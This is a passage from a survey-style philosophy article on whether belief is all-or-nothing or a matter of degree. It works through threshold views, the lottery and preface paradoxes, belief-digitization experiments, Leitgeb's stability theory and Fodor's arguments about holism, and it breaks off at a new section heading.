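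Surprisingly, the principle implies that being tall does not come in degrees, because being tall is having a height above a certain level. Moon accepts this, and says that "Billy is taller than Sandy" compares the boys' heights, since it can be true even if neither boy is tall.

The philosopher Roger Clarke criticises the principle in Clarke and Staffel's *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange of essays. Moon's claim about "taller" is not true of every comparison. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, then the floor is wet. The principle also seems to have counterexamples. Only the higher degrees of thirst count as being parched, yet one traveller can be more parched than another. Clarke concedes that Moon could redescribe them as two parched travellers, one of whom is thirstier, but sees no reason why we must.

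Once we know how thirsty each traveller is and that both are parched, there seems to be nothing left to discover that could settle this. The same goes for belief if the threshold view is right. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and Pia has a credence of 0.95 in rain and her neighbour 0.85. Whether Pia "believes it more" is then a choice of words. So Moon's argument, even if it succeeds, counts only against the phrase "degree of belief".

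Moon considers only levels of confidence as possible determinates of belief, but Williamson's paper suggests another candidate. For Williamson, believing something outright involves being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees, because people are less willing to rely on a premise when more is at stake. Pia may rely on the premise that it is raining when she chooses her shoes, but not when her neighbour asks whether to call off his outdoor wedding. The disposition also doesn't always match credence. A juror may think the accused very probably guilty but refuse to rely on his guilt until she has heard the closing arguments. But Williamson thinks a person must be sufficiently disposed to rely on something to count as believing it, so Moon's principle would again imply that belief itself has no degrees.

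### Earthquakes and marriages

A different objection is that there may be no such thing as ungraded belief. Schwarz, in *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, notes that we can speak of an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or just of an earthquake, yet nobody concludes that there are two kinds of earthquake, one with a magnitude and one without. Likewise, whenever someone expresses a belief, it makes sense to ask how strong it is, and it would be bizarre to answer that it is all-or-nothing and has no strength. How people use the word "belief" without specifying a degree is a question for linguists, just as the meaning of "earthquake" is.

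Moon could agree with much of this. Earthquakes have magnitudes, as deer have masses, but it doesn't follow that there are degrees of earthquake. Schwarz's comparison with earthquakes is less convincing against dualism, which is its real target. A tremor of magnitude 2 is a weak earthquake, but a credence of 0.1 in rain is not a weak belief that it will rain, so at most the upper part of the credence scale measures the strength of a belief. The comparison also assumes that what people call a belief is the same thing that has the strength. This is true of earthquakes, but dualists deny that it is true of belief.

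Schwarz does find one use for an ungraded notion of belief. We could say that a person believes something if and only if she is disposed to assent sincerely to a sentence that expresses it in a language she speaks. Schwarz thinks this captures one core use of the word "believe", though not all of them. This definition would leave babies and animals without beliefs.

Clarke agrees with Moon that the ordinary notion of belief has no degrees, but argues that credence is a technical notion that generalises it, as the notion of an ellipse generalises that of a circle. He imagines a country called Freedonia, where marriage was once all or nothing. Reformers notice that marriage combines many things, such as living together, sharing income and inheriting property, and that some of these come in degrees. They create a new legal relation, "matrimony", which also comes in degrees, with traditional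 marriage as the highest. Partners share income in proportion to their degree of matrimony, and above a certain degree a court cannot make them testify against each other.

Clarke thinks that Ramsey and de Finetti did something similar. Belief was already connected with action, since someone who believes that it will rain acts as if it will. Ramsey and de Finetti loosened this connection to cover people who act as if it will rain in some circumstances and not in others. If this is right, the oddity of "much belief" is no objection to counting graded credence as belief, just as the old grammar of "marriage" was no objection to the Freedonian reform.

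Clarke also denies that credence is confidence, because Ramsey and de Finetti defined it by preferences and bets, not by feeling. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, notes that many philosophers now think of credences as something like levels of confidence. Jackson also gives a reason to be wary of defining credences by behaviour: many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

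Clarke's history is a good reason to accept "degree of belief" as a name for credence. But it concerns what two theorists set out to define, so it can't show whether a person has one state that fits both notions or two separate states. The philosopher Julia Staffel replies that the name matters little. Staffel holds that people sometimes treat a claim as true, leaving the possibility that it is false out of their reasoning, and sometimes treat it as more or less likely. Only the second attitude comes in degrees, but we can call both belief if we like. It then matters more whether people really do both, which is partly a question for psychology.

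### Do people carry their doubts forward?

Suppose that Pia's car won't start. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the battery is flat and a 30 per cent chance that the starter motor has failed. If it is the battery, there is a 90 per cent chance that the garage will have the car ready tomorrow, but if it is the motor, the chance is only 20 per cent. To work out how likely it is that the car will be ready, she should take both possibilities into account:

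0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If she settles on the battery and forgets about the motor, she will say 0.9 instead. Suppose she learns the garage has a spare motor, which raises the 20 per cent to 80. The correct answer rises to 0.87, but if she has settled on the battery, she will still say 0.9. Psychologists can therefore change what follows from the less likely possibility and see whether people's predictions change.

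*The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examines the idea that people settle on the most likely possibility when they reason from one uncertain conclusion to another. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) tested this idea against the theory that people take account of both likely and unlikely possibilities. In its first two experiments, people reasoned from competing explanations and ignored all but the best one. In another, they ignored the less likely possibility even when only prior probabilities made it less likely. But people could do the calculation when the experimenters told them every probability they needed.

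Five years later, Johnson, Merchant and Keil's *Belief digitization* reported eight studies in which people learned about two hypotheses that fitted the same information, one more plausible than the other. People acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when they made predictions. The researchers call this reasoning "digital" because people treat uncertain information as either true or false.

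Johnson and Hill, in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, found the same pattern when people predicted the prices of financial assets. People, including those with investing experience, ignored what would follow from the less likely event even when told it had a probability as high as 30 per cent. This may seem to conflict with the experiment in which people managed the calculation, but perhaps people use an unlikely possibility only when they are given all the numbers and have little left to do but arithmetic.

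Johnson and colleagues argue that their results challenge the assumption that probabilities reflect degrees of belief. But the people in these studies did give the less plausible hypothesis some probability when asked, so they seem to have had a graded attitude but not used it.

Jonathan Weisberg's *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) draws the dualist conclusion from psychological research, arguing that categorical and graded belief both exist and that neither is more fundamental. The research comes from three areas. The first is judgement and decision-making, which includes experiments like these. The second is cognitive closure, or how people come to treat a question as settled and stop looking for evidence. The third is memory and metacognition, people's monitoring of their own thinking. As Jackson summarises the argument, people treat a proposition as simply true in some situations and as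 more or less probable in others, and having two attitudes would best explain this. Weisberg thinks the two normally cooperate and make reasoning more efficient.

A defender of the threshold view can explain the results without a second attitude. Someone adding up a bill in her head may treat £19.80 as £20, but she doesn't form a new opinion about the price. Similarly, Pia may have only a credence of 0.7 and round it up when the full calculation is too much trouble. This explanation fits the fact that people do better when they have all the numbers.

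But the most likely option may not clear a threshold. When there are only two possibilities, at least one has a probability of 0.5 or more, whereas in a race of five horses the favourite's chance may be only 0.3. If people reasoned as though that favourite were certain to win, they would be relying on something they thought was probably false. It would be hard to describe this as rounding up a high credence, and also strange to call it outright belief.

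The experiments give good evidence that people often drop the less likely possibility when they reason, but they don't show that people believe the likelier one. As Williamson points out, engineers use Newtonian mechanics because it is simple and accurate enough, although they know it is strictly false. Pia might likewise assume that the battery is flat just to plan her day. If she believed it, we would also expect her to tell her neighbour so without hedging, and to be surprised if the mechanic found a broken motor. We can't tell whether she would from her prediction about when the car will be ready. Whether relying on the likelier possibility in reasoning amounts to believing it depends on what we require of belief.

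Dualists often say that outright beliefs keep reasoning simple by letting people ignore small chances of error. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* argues that this raises a puzzle, because people don't ignore such chances in every situation and so must be able to switch between a belief and the credence behind it. Suppose Pia has spent the morning planning on the assumption that it will rain, and then someone offers her a bet on the weather. She has to recover her original credence of 0.9 in rain and correct everything she has since concluded by assuming it. Doing this properly could take as much calculation as the belief had saved. People may not do it properly, in which case dualists should expect people's beliefs and credences to conflict fairly often.

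### What people say about other people's beliefs

In preliminary studies that Jackson describes, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo told people about a man called John who had strong evidence for a claim, presented in either a religious or a matter-of-fact context. People then filled in the blank in "John ___ that", followed by the claim. They were more likely to say that John "believes" it in the religious context and that he "thinks" it in the matter-of-fact one. They were also more likely to describe his attitude as all or nothing in the religious context and as a matter of probability in the other.

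Jackson regards this as tentative support for dualism, but warns that such studies most directly show what ordinary people think about the mind, and ordinary people may be mistaken. A simpler explanation could be that people avoid numbers out of tact, because a believer who gives a doctrine a probability of 85 per cent sounds half-hearted. Sometimes there is also no obvious way to arrive at a number. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* contrasts the belief that bribery is immoral with the belief that there is an 80 per cent chance of a Democrat winning the next election. Polls can help people put a number on the election, but nothing similar exists for bribery.

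### Reasoning with numbers and without words

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that some experiments support the belief-first view. In one version of a problem Jackson describes, people read that 10 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer and that 8 of those 10 will have a positive mammogram. In another, they read that a woman has a 1 per cent chance of having breast cancer and, if she has it, an 80 per cent chance of a positive mammogram. People who get the first version are much better at working out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. If 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, for instance, only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer, or about 8 per cent.

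Holton argues that if uncertainty consisted in the strength of an attitude, the version with percentages ought to be easy, because the percentages would tell people exactly how strong their attitudes should be. But people reason better when the numbers are part of what they are thinking about. Jackson replies that everyone in the debate accepts that people have some beliefs about probability, and that these may be useful in reasoning even if credences don't consist in them. The version with whole numbers also involves easier arithmetic, which alone may explain the difference.

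Research on infants avoids the complications of numbers and words. Psychologists disagree about how babies manage the tasks involving uncertainty that Rowbottom mentions. When a baby who likes red balls crawls towards the box more likely to produce one, she may be following a simple rule, such as avoiding the box with more blue balls. She may be ranking the outcomes as more and less possible. Or her brain may be computing probabilities, as the psychologists Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu have proposed. They have even suggested that human learners may have "an intuitive notion of probability", which would support the belief-first view.

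Rowbottom thinks it implausible that infants represent probability in any of the senses philosophers have defined, such as how often something happens in a given class of cases. But few adults could state any of those definitions either, and a baby, like the boy on the glass-bottomed bridge, might need only a rough notion of probability. There would be little reason to think she had this notion unless an experiment showed that she used it for very different things, such as balls in a box and the chance that her father will come when she cries.

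Defenders of the belief-first view reply differently about simpler animals. A honeybee may visit a place with a 90 per cent chance of nectar before one with a 50 per cent chance. Jackson reports their reply that a mechanism in the bee explains this without any mental state, so the bee has neither credences nor beliefs about probability. Biologists might discover exactly how the mechanism works without settling whether this reply is right. The bee has credences if a credence is just a readiness to act that varies with the odds, as Ramsey's definition suggests, but it almost certainly has none if a credence is a belief about what is likely.

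## Arguments from rationality: lotteries, prefaces and thresholds

People often reason badly, so studies of how they think don't settle how their beliefs and credences ought to fit together. Philosophers have mostly tested the threshold view on that question. If believing something just is having a high enough credence in it, then it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. Richard Foley drew this conclusion and named it the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The thesis works well for one proposition at a time, but problems arise when a person has opinions about many propositions at once.

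### A lottery and a book

Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and Pia knows that exactly one will win. For each ticket, her credence that it will lose should be 0.999. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. But together, these beliefs imply that all 1,000 tickets will lose, and her credence in that is 0. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961.

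A higher threshold only calls for a bigger lottery. With n tickets, the credence that a given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/n. As Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, notes, the paradox arises for a threshold t whenever

n > 1/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.99 therefore fails for any lottery with more than 100 tickets, and a threshold of 0.9999 fails for any with more than 10,000.

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, concerns beliefs that are harder to give up. A historian has written a book that makes 200 claims. She has checked them all and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, her credence that the whole book is correct should be

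0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

She expects about two mistakes, and like many authors she apologises in the preface for whatever errors remain. She still believes each claim and has no reason to withdraw one rather than another. If the book made 300 such claims, her credence that it contained an error would be about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, she would then believe outright that it did, so her beliefs could not all be true.

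Many people hesitate to say they believe a particular ticket will lose, so a philosopher can deny that Pia should believe it. It is much less plausible that the historian shouldn't believe what she wrote.

### What each side gives up

The lottery paradox brings three principles into conflict:

- Threshold: it is rational to believe whatever it is rational to have a high enough credence in, where "high enough" is some level below 1.
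- Conjunction: if it is rational to believe P and rational to believe Q, it is rational to believe P and Q together.
- Consistency: it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Hardly anyone gives up consistency in this sense, and Foley gives up conjunction instead. In his view, a rational person can knowingly hold beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as she doesn't join them into a single contradictory belief. Joining beliefs is risky because a person's doubt about a conjunction can be as large as the sum of her doubts about its parts. If a rational person has a credence of 0.99 in each of two claims, her credence in their conjunction is at least 0.98. For ten such claims the minimum is 0.9, and for 200 it is zero. So the threshold view allows people to draw conclusions from a few premises at a time. But a detective who argues flawlessly from thirty things she rationally believes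 may not be entitled to believe her conclusion, and many philosophers find this unacceptable. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, follow Foley's approach and use versions of both paradoxes to work out more exactly how belief is related to confidence.

Another argument on Foley's side treats each belief as a gamble on the truth. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1 point and a false one costs L points. For someone whose credence in a proposition is c, believing it has an expected value of

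c − (1 − c)L,

which is positive when c is greater than L/(1 + L). If a false belief costs 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. Pia does well by believing of each ticket that it will lose, because she gains 999 points and loses only 9. If she also believes that all the tickets will lose, she loses another 9 points for certain. This also suggests a reply to the complaint that any threshold below 1 is arbitrary. Keefe asks why belief should begin at 0.75 and not at 0.749, and mentions the alternative of a vague threshold. On the gambling account, the threshold is wherever the believer's aversion to error puts it. But the account assumes that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of their separate values. Someone who wants a single picture of the world to reason from will also care whether her beliefs can all be true.

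Others keep conjunction and reject the threshold, for example by requiring a credence of 1 for belief. Anyone who is certain of each of ten things is certain of all ten, so the ordinary paradoxes do not arise. But if credences guide bets, anyone with a credence of 1 in a proposition should accept any bet on it. Jackson describes a bet that pays a dollar if the proposition is true and has the person tortured for the rest of her life if it is false. Few people would take this bet even on simple arithmetic, which suggests that few people have a credence of 1 in anything.

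The philosopher Martin Smith thinks the historian can rationally believe that everything in her book is true, even though her credence in that is 0.13. His view keeps the conjunction principle by allowing rational belief with low credence.

### Buses and stolen phones

Someone who won't say that her lottery ticket will lose may readily believe a football score in the newspaper, although misprints are more common than winning tickets. A popular explanation is that her evidence about the ticket is purely statistical, meaning that it concerns how often tickets lose and has no connection with what happens to this one.

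Buchak supports this explanation with two cases. In the Blue Bus case, which legal scholars often discuss, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the blue buses in the city, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20 per cent. In the Green Bus case, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, but an eyewitness who is right 75 per cent of the time says the bus was the Green Bus Company's. Reasonable credences would be 0.8 that the Blue Bus Company was responsible and 0.75 that the Green Bus Company was. Yet most courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company on this evidence alone, and the claim against the Green Bus Company could succeed. Buchak thinks that reasonable belief follows the same pattern. If so, no credence threshold for belief is correct, even one that varies with the stakes, because the stakes are the same in both cases.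 Anyone who thinks that 0.75 is too low for belief can change the figures to 95 per cent of the buses and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time.

In another of Buchak's examples, someone leaves a seminar room and returns to find her phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and she knows that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Her credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but he could fairly protest that she has no evidence about him in particular. If men and women were equally likely to steal phones and a 90 per cent reliable witness reported seeing Jake take it, her credence would be slightly lower, at 0.9, but she could believe that he was guilty.

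A person can even lose a belief while becoming more confident that it is true. Kelly is on a game show and thinks that another contestant, who hates her, will choose the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. Then she learns that the winner will be drawn in a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she no longer believes that she won't win, only that she almost certainly won't.

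Buchak suggests that the difference is causal. If Jake looks guilty because he stole the phone, he wouldn't look guilty had he not stolen it, but he would still be a man. Two people could have the same credences about Jake even if one relies on his guilty look and the other on his sex, because probabilities alone don't generally distinguish causation from mere correlation.

A defender of credence might reply that statistical evidence produces less resilient credences, which new evidence would easily change. Buchak answers with a calculation. Suppose that, in each case, a new witness who is right 75 per cent of the time names the other company. The credence in the Blue Bus Company's guilt falls from 0.8 to

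(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57,

while the credence in the Green Bus Company's guilt falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The statistical credence remains the higher of the two.

These verdicts may have more to do with accusation than with belief. It would be unfair to accuse Jake because he is a man, but someone who kept quiet might still think he did it, at least in the weak everyday sense that Hawthorne and colleagues describe. People's reluctance to rely on statistics can also lead to mistakes. Jackson reports a case of Smith's in which a witness who is 85 per cent reliable says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but the company ran only 5 per cent of the buses in the area that day. Smith thinks it is still rational to believe the witness, although the credence that the bus was the company's should be only about 0.23. In 2,000 such accidents, the witness would blame the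 company correctly 85 times and wrongly 285 times. Anyone who believed the witness each time would be wrong in about three out of four of those cases, which is hard to call reasonable. If intuition is unreliable here, it is also weaker evidence in the original Blue Bus case. Buchak claims only that in at least some cases, statistical evidence supports a high credence without supporting belief.

### Certainty without belief

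Williamson gives a different argument from lotteries. Lottie has one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets. Her bets match a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will. Her ticket wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, since the chance of losing was 0.9999. If she had believed that her ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken, so her high credence was not that belief.

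Another of Williamson's characters, Indira, shows that the argument doesn't depend on the small remaining doubt. She knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that the first n tosses all land heads is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chance that every toss lands heads is exactly 0. Indira therefore has a credence of 1 that tails will come up at least once. But she doesn't rule out an endless run of heads, and that is what happens. Like Lottie, she has made no mistake. If Williamson is right, even the highest possible credence isn't enough for outright belief.

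Indira has good reason to be cautious. Every infinite sequence of heads and tails has a chance of 0, just like the run of heads. If she ruled out everything with a chance of 0, she would rule out every possible sequence, although she knows that one of them will occur. So the lottery paradox still arises for infinite lotteries, even with a threshold of 1.

A defender of the threshold view can say that Williamson's case is impossible, because if belief is just a credence of 1, Indira cannot have the credence without the belief. Williamson replies that her state of mind is easy to understand, and most readers will probably agree. It is less clear that she made no mistake. A real person in her position would be astonished by the endless heads, and might well say that she had been wrong to expect tails. The defender could also retreat to the claim that a credence of 1 permits belief without requiring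 it. That would preserve a weaker version of the Lockean thesis, but give up the view that belief is just high credence.

### Beliefs that survive new evidence

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep the conjunction principle without requiring certainty. On his theory, what matters for belief is that a proposition should remain probable as evidence comes in. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the definition. Write c(H | E) for a person's credence in H on the supposition that E is true. A proposition H is stable if

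c(H | E) > 1/2

for every E that is compatible with H and has a probability above 0. (Leitgeb also allows a stricter standard than one half.)

Suppose that Pia has lost her umbrella. Her credence is 0.5 that it is at home, 0.3 that it is at the office, 0.15 that it is on the train and 0.05 that it is in a café. "It is at home" is not stable, because its credence is not above one half. "It is at home or at the office" has a credence of 0.8. Short of refuting this proposition, the evidence that would lower its credence most is that the umbrella is not at home. The remaining possibilities add up to 0.5, and the office accounts for 0.3 of that, so her credence would fall to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is still above one half, and the proposition is therefore stable. In general, with the threshold at one half, a proposition is stable if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the excluded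 possibilities put together.

According to Leitgeb's stability rule, Pia believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it. She believes that the umbrella is at home or at the office, and therefore that it is not in the café. She believes exactly the propositions in which she has a credence of at least 0.8, so she has a threshold after all. She can also believe any conjunction of these propositions, because they are all true if the umbrella is at home or at the office. A more permissive version of the theory lets her choose any stable proposition as her strongest belief. She could then believe only that the umbrella isn't in the café, with a threshold of 0.95.

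In the lottery, Pia cannot believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, but if she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, it would drop to 0.5. The only stable proposition is that one of the 1,000 tickets will win.

This result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes only between ticket 1 winning and ticket 1 losing, she doesn't consider evidence about the other tickets, and she believes that ticket 1 will lose. The umbrella case has the same problem. Suppose that Pia also wonders how a die will land, so that each of the four places now covers six possibilities. The office then contributes six possibilities of 0.05 each, and each is less probable than the train and the café together. No stable proposition rules out any of the four places, so Pia loses her belief about the umbrella because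 she has thought about a die. This is odd even if, as Leitgeb accepts, belief depends strongly on context.

Mierzewski studies how beliefs under the stability rule change when a person learns something. These changes can violate the standard principles for revising beliefs, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Reasoning by cases also often fails. Suppose Pia's credences are 0.3 in rain with a west wind, 0.2 in a dry day with a west wind, 0.3 in rain with an east wind and 0.2 in a dry day with an east wind. Her credence in rain is 0.6, but it isn't stable, because it falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, on the supposition that it won't both rain and blow from the east. So she doesn't believe that it will rain. If she learns that the wind is from the west, her credence in rain is still 0.6 but is now stable, so she believes that it will rain. The same is true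 if she learns that the wind is from the east. She can work out in advance that she will believe it whichever she learns, but under the rule she can't believe it yet.

The theory doesn't explain the bus cases either. Buchak shows by calculation that when an opposing witness testifies, the credence people won't turn into a belief falls less than the credence they will turn into one.

### Why a rule cannot take propositions one at a time

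The umbrella example suggests that whether Pia should believe a proposition depends on her other credences too. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, prove that something like this is unavoidable. They consider any rule that sorts combinations of credences and outright beliefs into rational and irrational ones. The rule may leave people some choice, by allowing several sets of beliefs to go with the same credences. Dietrich and List show that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

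- Every set of credences that obeys the laws of probability is allowed.
- A rational person's beliefs can all be true together, and she believes everything that follows from them.
- A credence of 1 in a proposition requires belief in it.
- At least sometimes, a credence below 1 also requires belief.
- Whether a person must believe a proposition depends only on her credence in that proposition.

Earlier work by Dietrich and List covered only rules on which a person's credences completely fix her beliefs. The newer theorem also applies if credences leave beliefs partly open, as the dualist holds, so adopting that view does not avoid the result.

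Any one of the conditions can be dropped. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies threshold beliefs that include all their consequences, but most thresholds produce such beliefs only for some sets of credences, and there seems to be no reason to call the other sets irrational. Another option is to require only that people believe what follows from each of their beliefs taken singly. A threshold can then work if it is high enough. Let k be the size of the largest group of propositions that cannot all be true but could be if any one were removed. A threshold of (k − 1)/k keeps beliefs consistent, because if k propositions each have a credence above it, their probabilities of being false add up to less than 1, which leaves some chance that all of them are true. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, k is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.999. Pia's credence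 that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, which does not exceed the threshold, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. But the threshold approaches 1 as people consider a larger number of closely connected questions.

Dietrich and List prefer to give up the last condition, which they call locality. Leitgeb's theory gives it up, since Pia's threshold depends on all her credences. A rule that applies a threshold to a person's beliefs as a whole also gives it up. Suppose the historian may hold any set of beliefs that includes its own consequences and whose conjunction has a credence above 0.1. She can then believe all 200 claims and that the entire book is true, because her credence in their conjunction is 0.13. The 0.1 threshold is only an illustration, and it would let people believe some very improbable things.

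The theorem applies only to propositions with enough logical connections between them. Someone with opinions about tomorrow's weather and next year's inflation, but none about how the two combine, could use an ordinary threshold without violating the other conditions. But most people's opinions are connected in many ways. If their beliefs should obey those conditions, high credence in a proposition cannot be enough to require belief in it. On the stability rule, however, a person's credences taken together still determine everything she ought to believe, once the standard and the way of dividing up the possibilities are settled. So the theorem doesn't show that belief is something over and above credence.

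### From rational attitudes to actual ones

Whether rational beliefs obey the conjunction principle is a separate question from whether a particular person's beliefs are high credences. Buchak says explicitly that the argument about the buses concerns how a reasonable person's beliefs and credences are related, and doesn't directly address how the two mental states themselves are related. Jackson also distinguishes how far the two attitudes can diverge in a mind from how far they can diverge in a rational one. She describes Jim, who is jealous and can't stop believing that his partner is unfaithful, although he admits that his evidence is thin and that the belief is probably false. Jim is irrational on any theory, but if Jackson describes him correctly, belief without high credence is psychologically possible, and that counts against the threshold view more directly than a paradox does. A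 defender of the view could reply that Jim's confidence rises and falls with his mood, or that he has a persistent fear rather than a belief.

The paradoxes have less direct force than Williamson's examples because the principles behind them are ideals. Nobody believes everything that follows from her beliefs. If belief is just high credence, rational people may not need to believe the conjunctions of what they believe, as Foley holds. Williamson's examples need only be psychologically possible. If someone like Indira could exist, even as an irrational person, then a credence of 1 is not the same as belief.

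### Limited memory and risky choices

Holton argues from the limits of human minds. He thinks outright beliefs are like intentions. A family that decides each morning who will collect the children can stop thinking about it. If it kept every option open, it would have to keep track of what each member would do in each situation. Someone who reasoned only with credences would also have too much to track, since they would have to remember every possibility, its probability, and how that probability depends on others. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and twenty have more than a million, but a person who settles the questions outright has only ten or twenty answers to remember.

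Outright beliefs also make inference easier. Someone who believes that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and then finds that they are not in her coat, concludes that they are in her bag. Credences in the premises do not settle a credence in the conclusion, just as Pia's credences in rain and in wind did not settle her credence in both. Williamson points out that if she is 80 per cent confident of each premise, her credence in the conclusion could be anything from 60 to 80 per cent.

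Holton, who favours the belief-first view, concludes that people don't form credences at all. They can be unsure of something without thinking about its probability, as people were long before anyone had a theory of probability. The argument about memory is convincing against the idea that people carry a complete set of credences, but few philosophers hold that idea, and Rowbottom's answer to the charge of clutter doesn't depend on it. Williamson, who shares some of Holton's doubts, allows that unconscious processes in perception and movement may calculate with probabilities, since each deals with only a narrow range of possibilities.

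Buchak argues that even an ideally rational person with unlimited memory would need outright beliefs, if our practices of blame are sound. Whether it is reasonable to blame someone depends on the kind of evidence against them as well as its strength, and on her view belief reflects differences in the kind of evidence that credence misses. Belief would then be more than an aid to limited memory.

Defenders of credence reply that belief alone cannot guide risky choices. Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2016), in *Belief without credence*, take this argument seriously. Suppose an insurer offers you five years of cover against car theft for $10. Thefts are rare where you live, so you believe your car won't be stolen and you would therefore be better off keeping the $10. Yet it seems rational to buy the insurance. Credence can explain why. If the car is worth $8,000 and your credence in a theft is 0.01,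 your expected loss without insurance is $80, which is more than the $10 premium.

Carter and colleagues suggest that people have several on-or-off attitudes, some stronger than belief and some weaker. Like belief, and unlike credence, each is either correct or incorrect depending on whether the proposition is true. Belief is the weakest of these attitudes that normally makes it rational to take a proposition for granted when deciding what to do. When more is at stake, a person needs a stronger attitude. You believe that your car won't be stolen, but you don't have the stronger attitude that would justify refusing cheap insurance. They aim only to show that we can explain risky choices without treating credence as basic, and don't claim to show that belief is basic.

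Their proposal handles a single offer well, but suppose the insurer keeps raising the price. With a credence of 0.01 in a theft, you should pay up to $80 and refuse at $81, and a slightly different credence would move that limit by a few dollars. A short series of on-or-off attitudes could produce only a few such limits. To match every change of price, Carter and colleagues would need so many attitudes that the series would closely resemble a scale of credence. They could answer that real car owners are not so precise, and that hardly anyone could say whether she would pay $80 but not $81.

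## Arguments from content: holism and the strength of belief

Both sides of the car insurance argument assume that a person can become more or less sure of the same thing, for example, that nobody will steal her car. Holism about content puts this in doubt. If the content of a belief depends on everything the believer takes to bear on it, new evidence can change what she believes as well as how confident she is.

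### Epistemic liaisons

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor called P an "epistemic liaison" of Q if a thinker takes the truth or falsity of P to be relevant to whether Q is true. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, gives the example of wondering whether the Razorbacks, a basketball team, won last night. The sports page of the morning paper is relevant, but the greenness of the grass is not. Relevance here depends only on the thinker's own view. If Pia thinks that a red sunset makes rain less likely the next day, the sunset's colour is an epistemic liaison of rain for her, even if she is wrong.

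Fodor defined holism as the view that all of a belief's epistemic liaisons, the things a person takes to bear on it, together determine its content. Two people then share a belief only if its liaisons are exactly the same for both. Fodor held the opposite view, atomism, which his later work defines as the view that having one concept never requires having any other (quoted in Stainton and Viger 2000). Block (1998) reports in *Holism* that Fodor even thought there could be a mind with only one belief.

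Fodor thought that every argument for holism had the same form, which Senor sets out in three steps:

1. At least some of a belief's epistemic liaisons help to determine its content.
2. There is no principled way to say which ones do, so either none of them do or all of them do.
3. Therefore, all of them do.

The first step is plausible. It is hard to see how someone could believe that Tom is a bachelor without seeing a wedding certificate with his name on it as relevant. But the same person may also think that bachelors dislike commitment, which doesn't seem to be part of what "bachelor" means. The second step denies that we can separate these two kinds of connection. It draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction between sentences that are true purely because of what their words mean and sentences whose truth also depends on the world.

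Degrees of confidence don't seem to distinguish beliefs that help determine a word's meaning from beliefs that don't. Someone may be as certain that every bachelor is shorter than the Eiffel Tower as she is that every bachelor is unmarried, but the height of the Eiffel Tower has nothing to do with what "bachelor" means.

Block is sympathetic to holism but calls the second step fallacious. No principled line separates the number of hairs that leaves a man bald from the number that doesn't, but nobody concludes that all men are bald. This objection also affects Fodor, who accepted the second step, rejected the first, and concluded that no epistemic liaisons determine content. If a blurred line is good enough, some connections could determine content and others not, a middle position called molecularism. Its defenders still have to say roughly where the line falls, and they disagree about how.

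Fodor objected to holism mainly because he thought it would make a science of the mind impossible. Suppose two opera lovers both say that Maria Callas was better than Renata Tebaldi, but only one of them takes Robert J. Lurtsema's opinion to be relevant. Under holism as Fodor defines it, they have different beliefs. Hardly any two people agree about everything that is relevant to a question, so hardly any two people share a belief, and one person hardly ever has the same belief at two different times. But psychology explains behaviour by generalisations about everyone who believes or wants a certain thing, such as Fodor's example in *Concepts* (1998) that thirsty people seek water. If nobody else has my concept of water, nobody else has ever wanted a drink of water, and the generalisation applies only to me. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, says that Fodor also rejected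 holism because he thought it led to relativism, which he found deeply offensive.

Jones and colleagues call this version of holism a straw man. They can't think of anyone who has explicitly held that a single difference in epistemic liaisons makes a difference in content. Stich, one of the paper's three authors, is the holist quoted at greatest length in *Psychosemantics*, and he had claimed only that two people share a belief if the beliefs surrounding it are similar enough. On his view, a person could ignore Lurtsema and still agree with Lurtsema's admirers about Callas.

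### Mrs T and President McKinley

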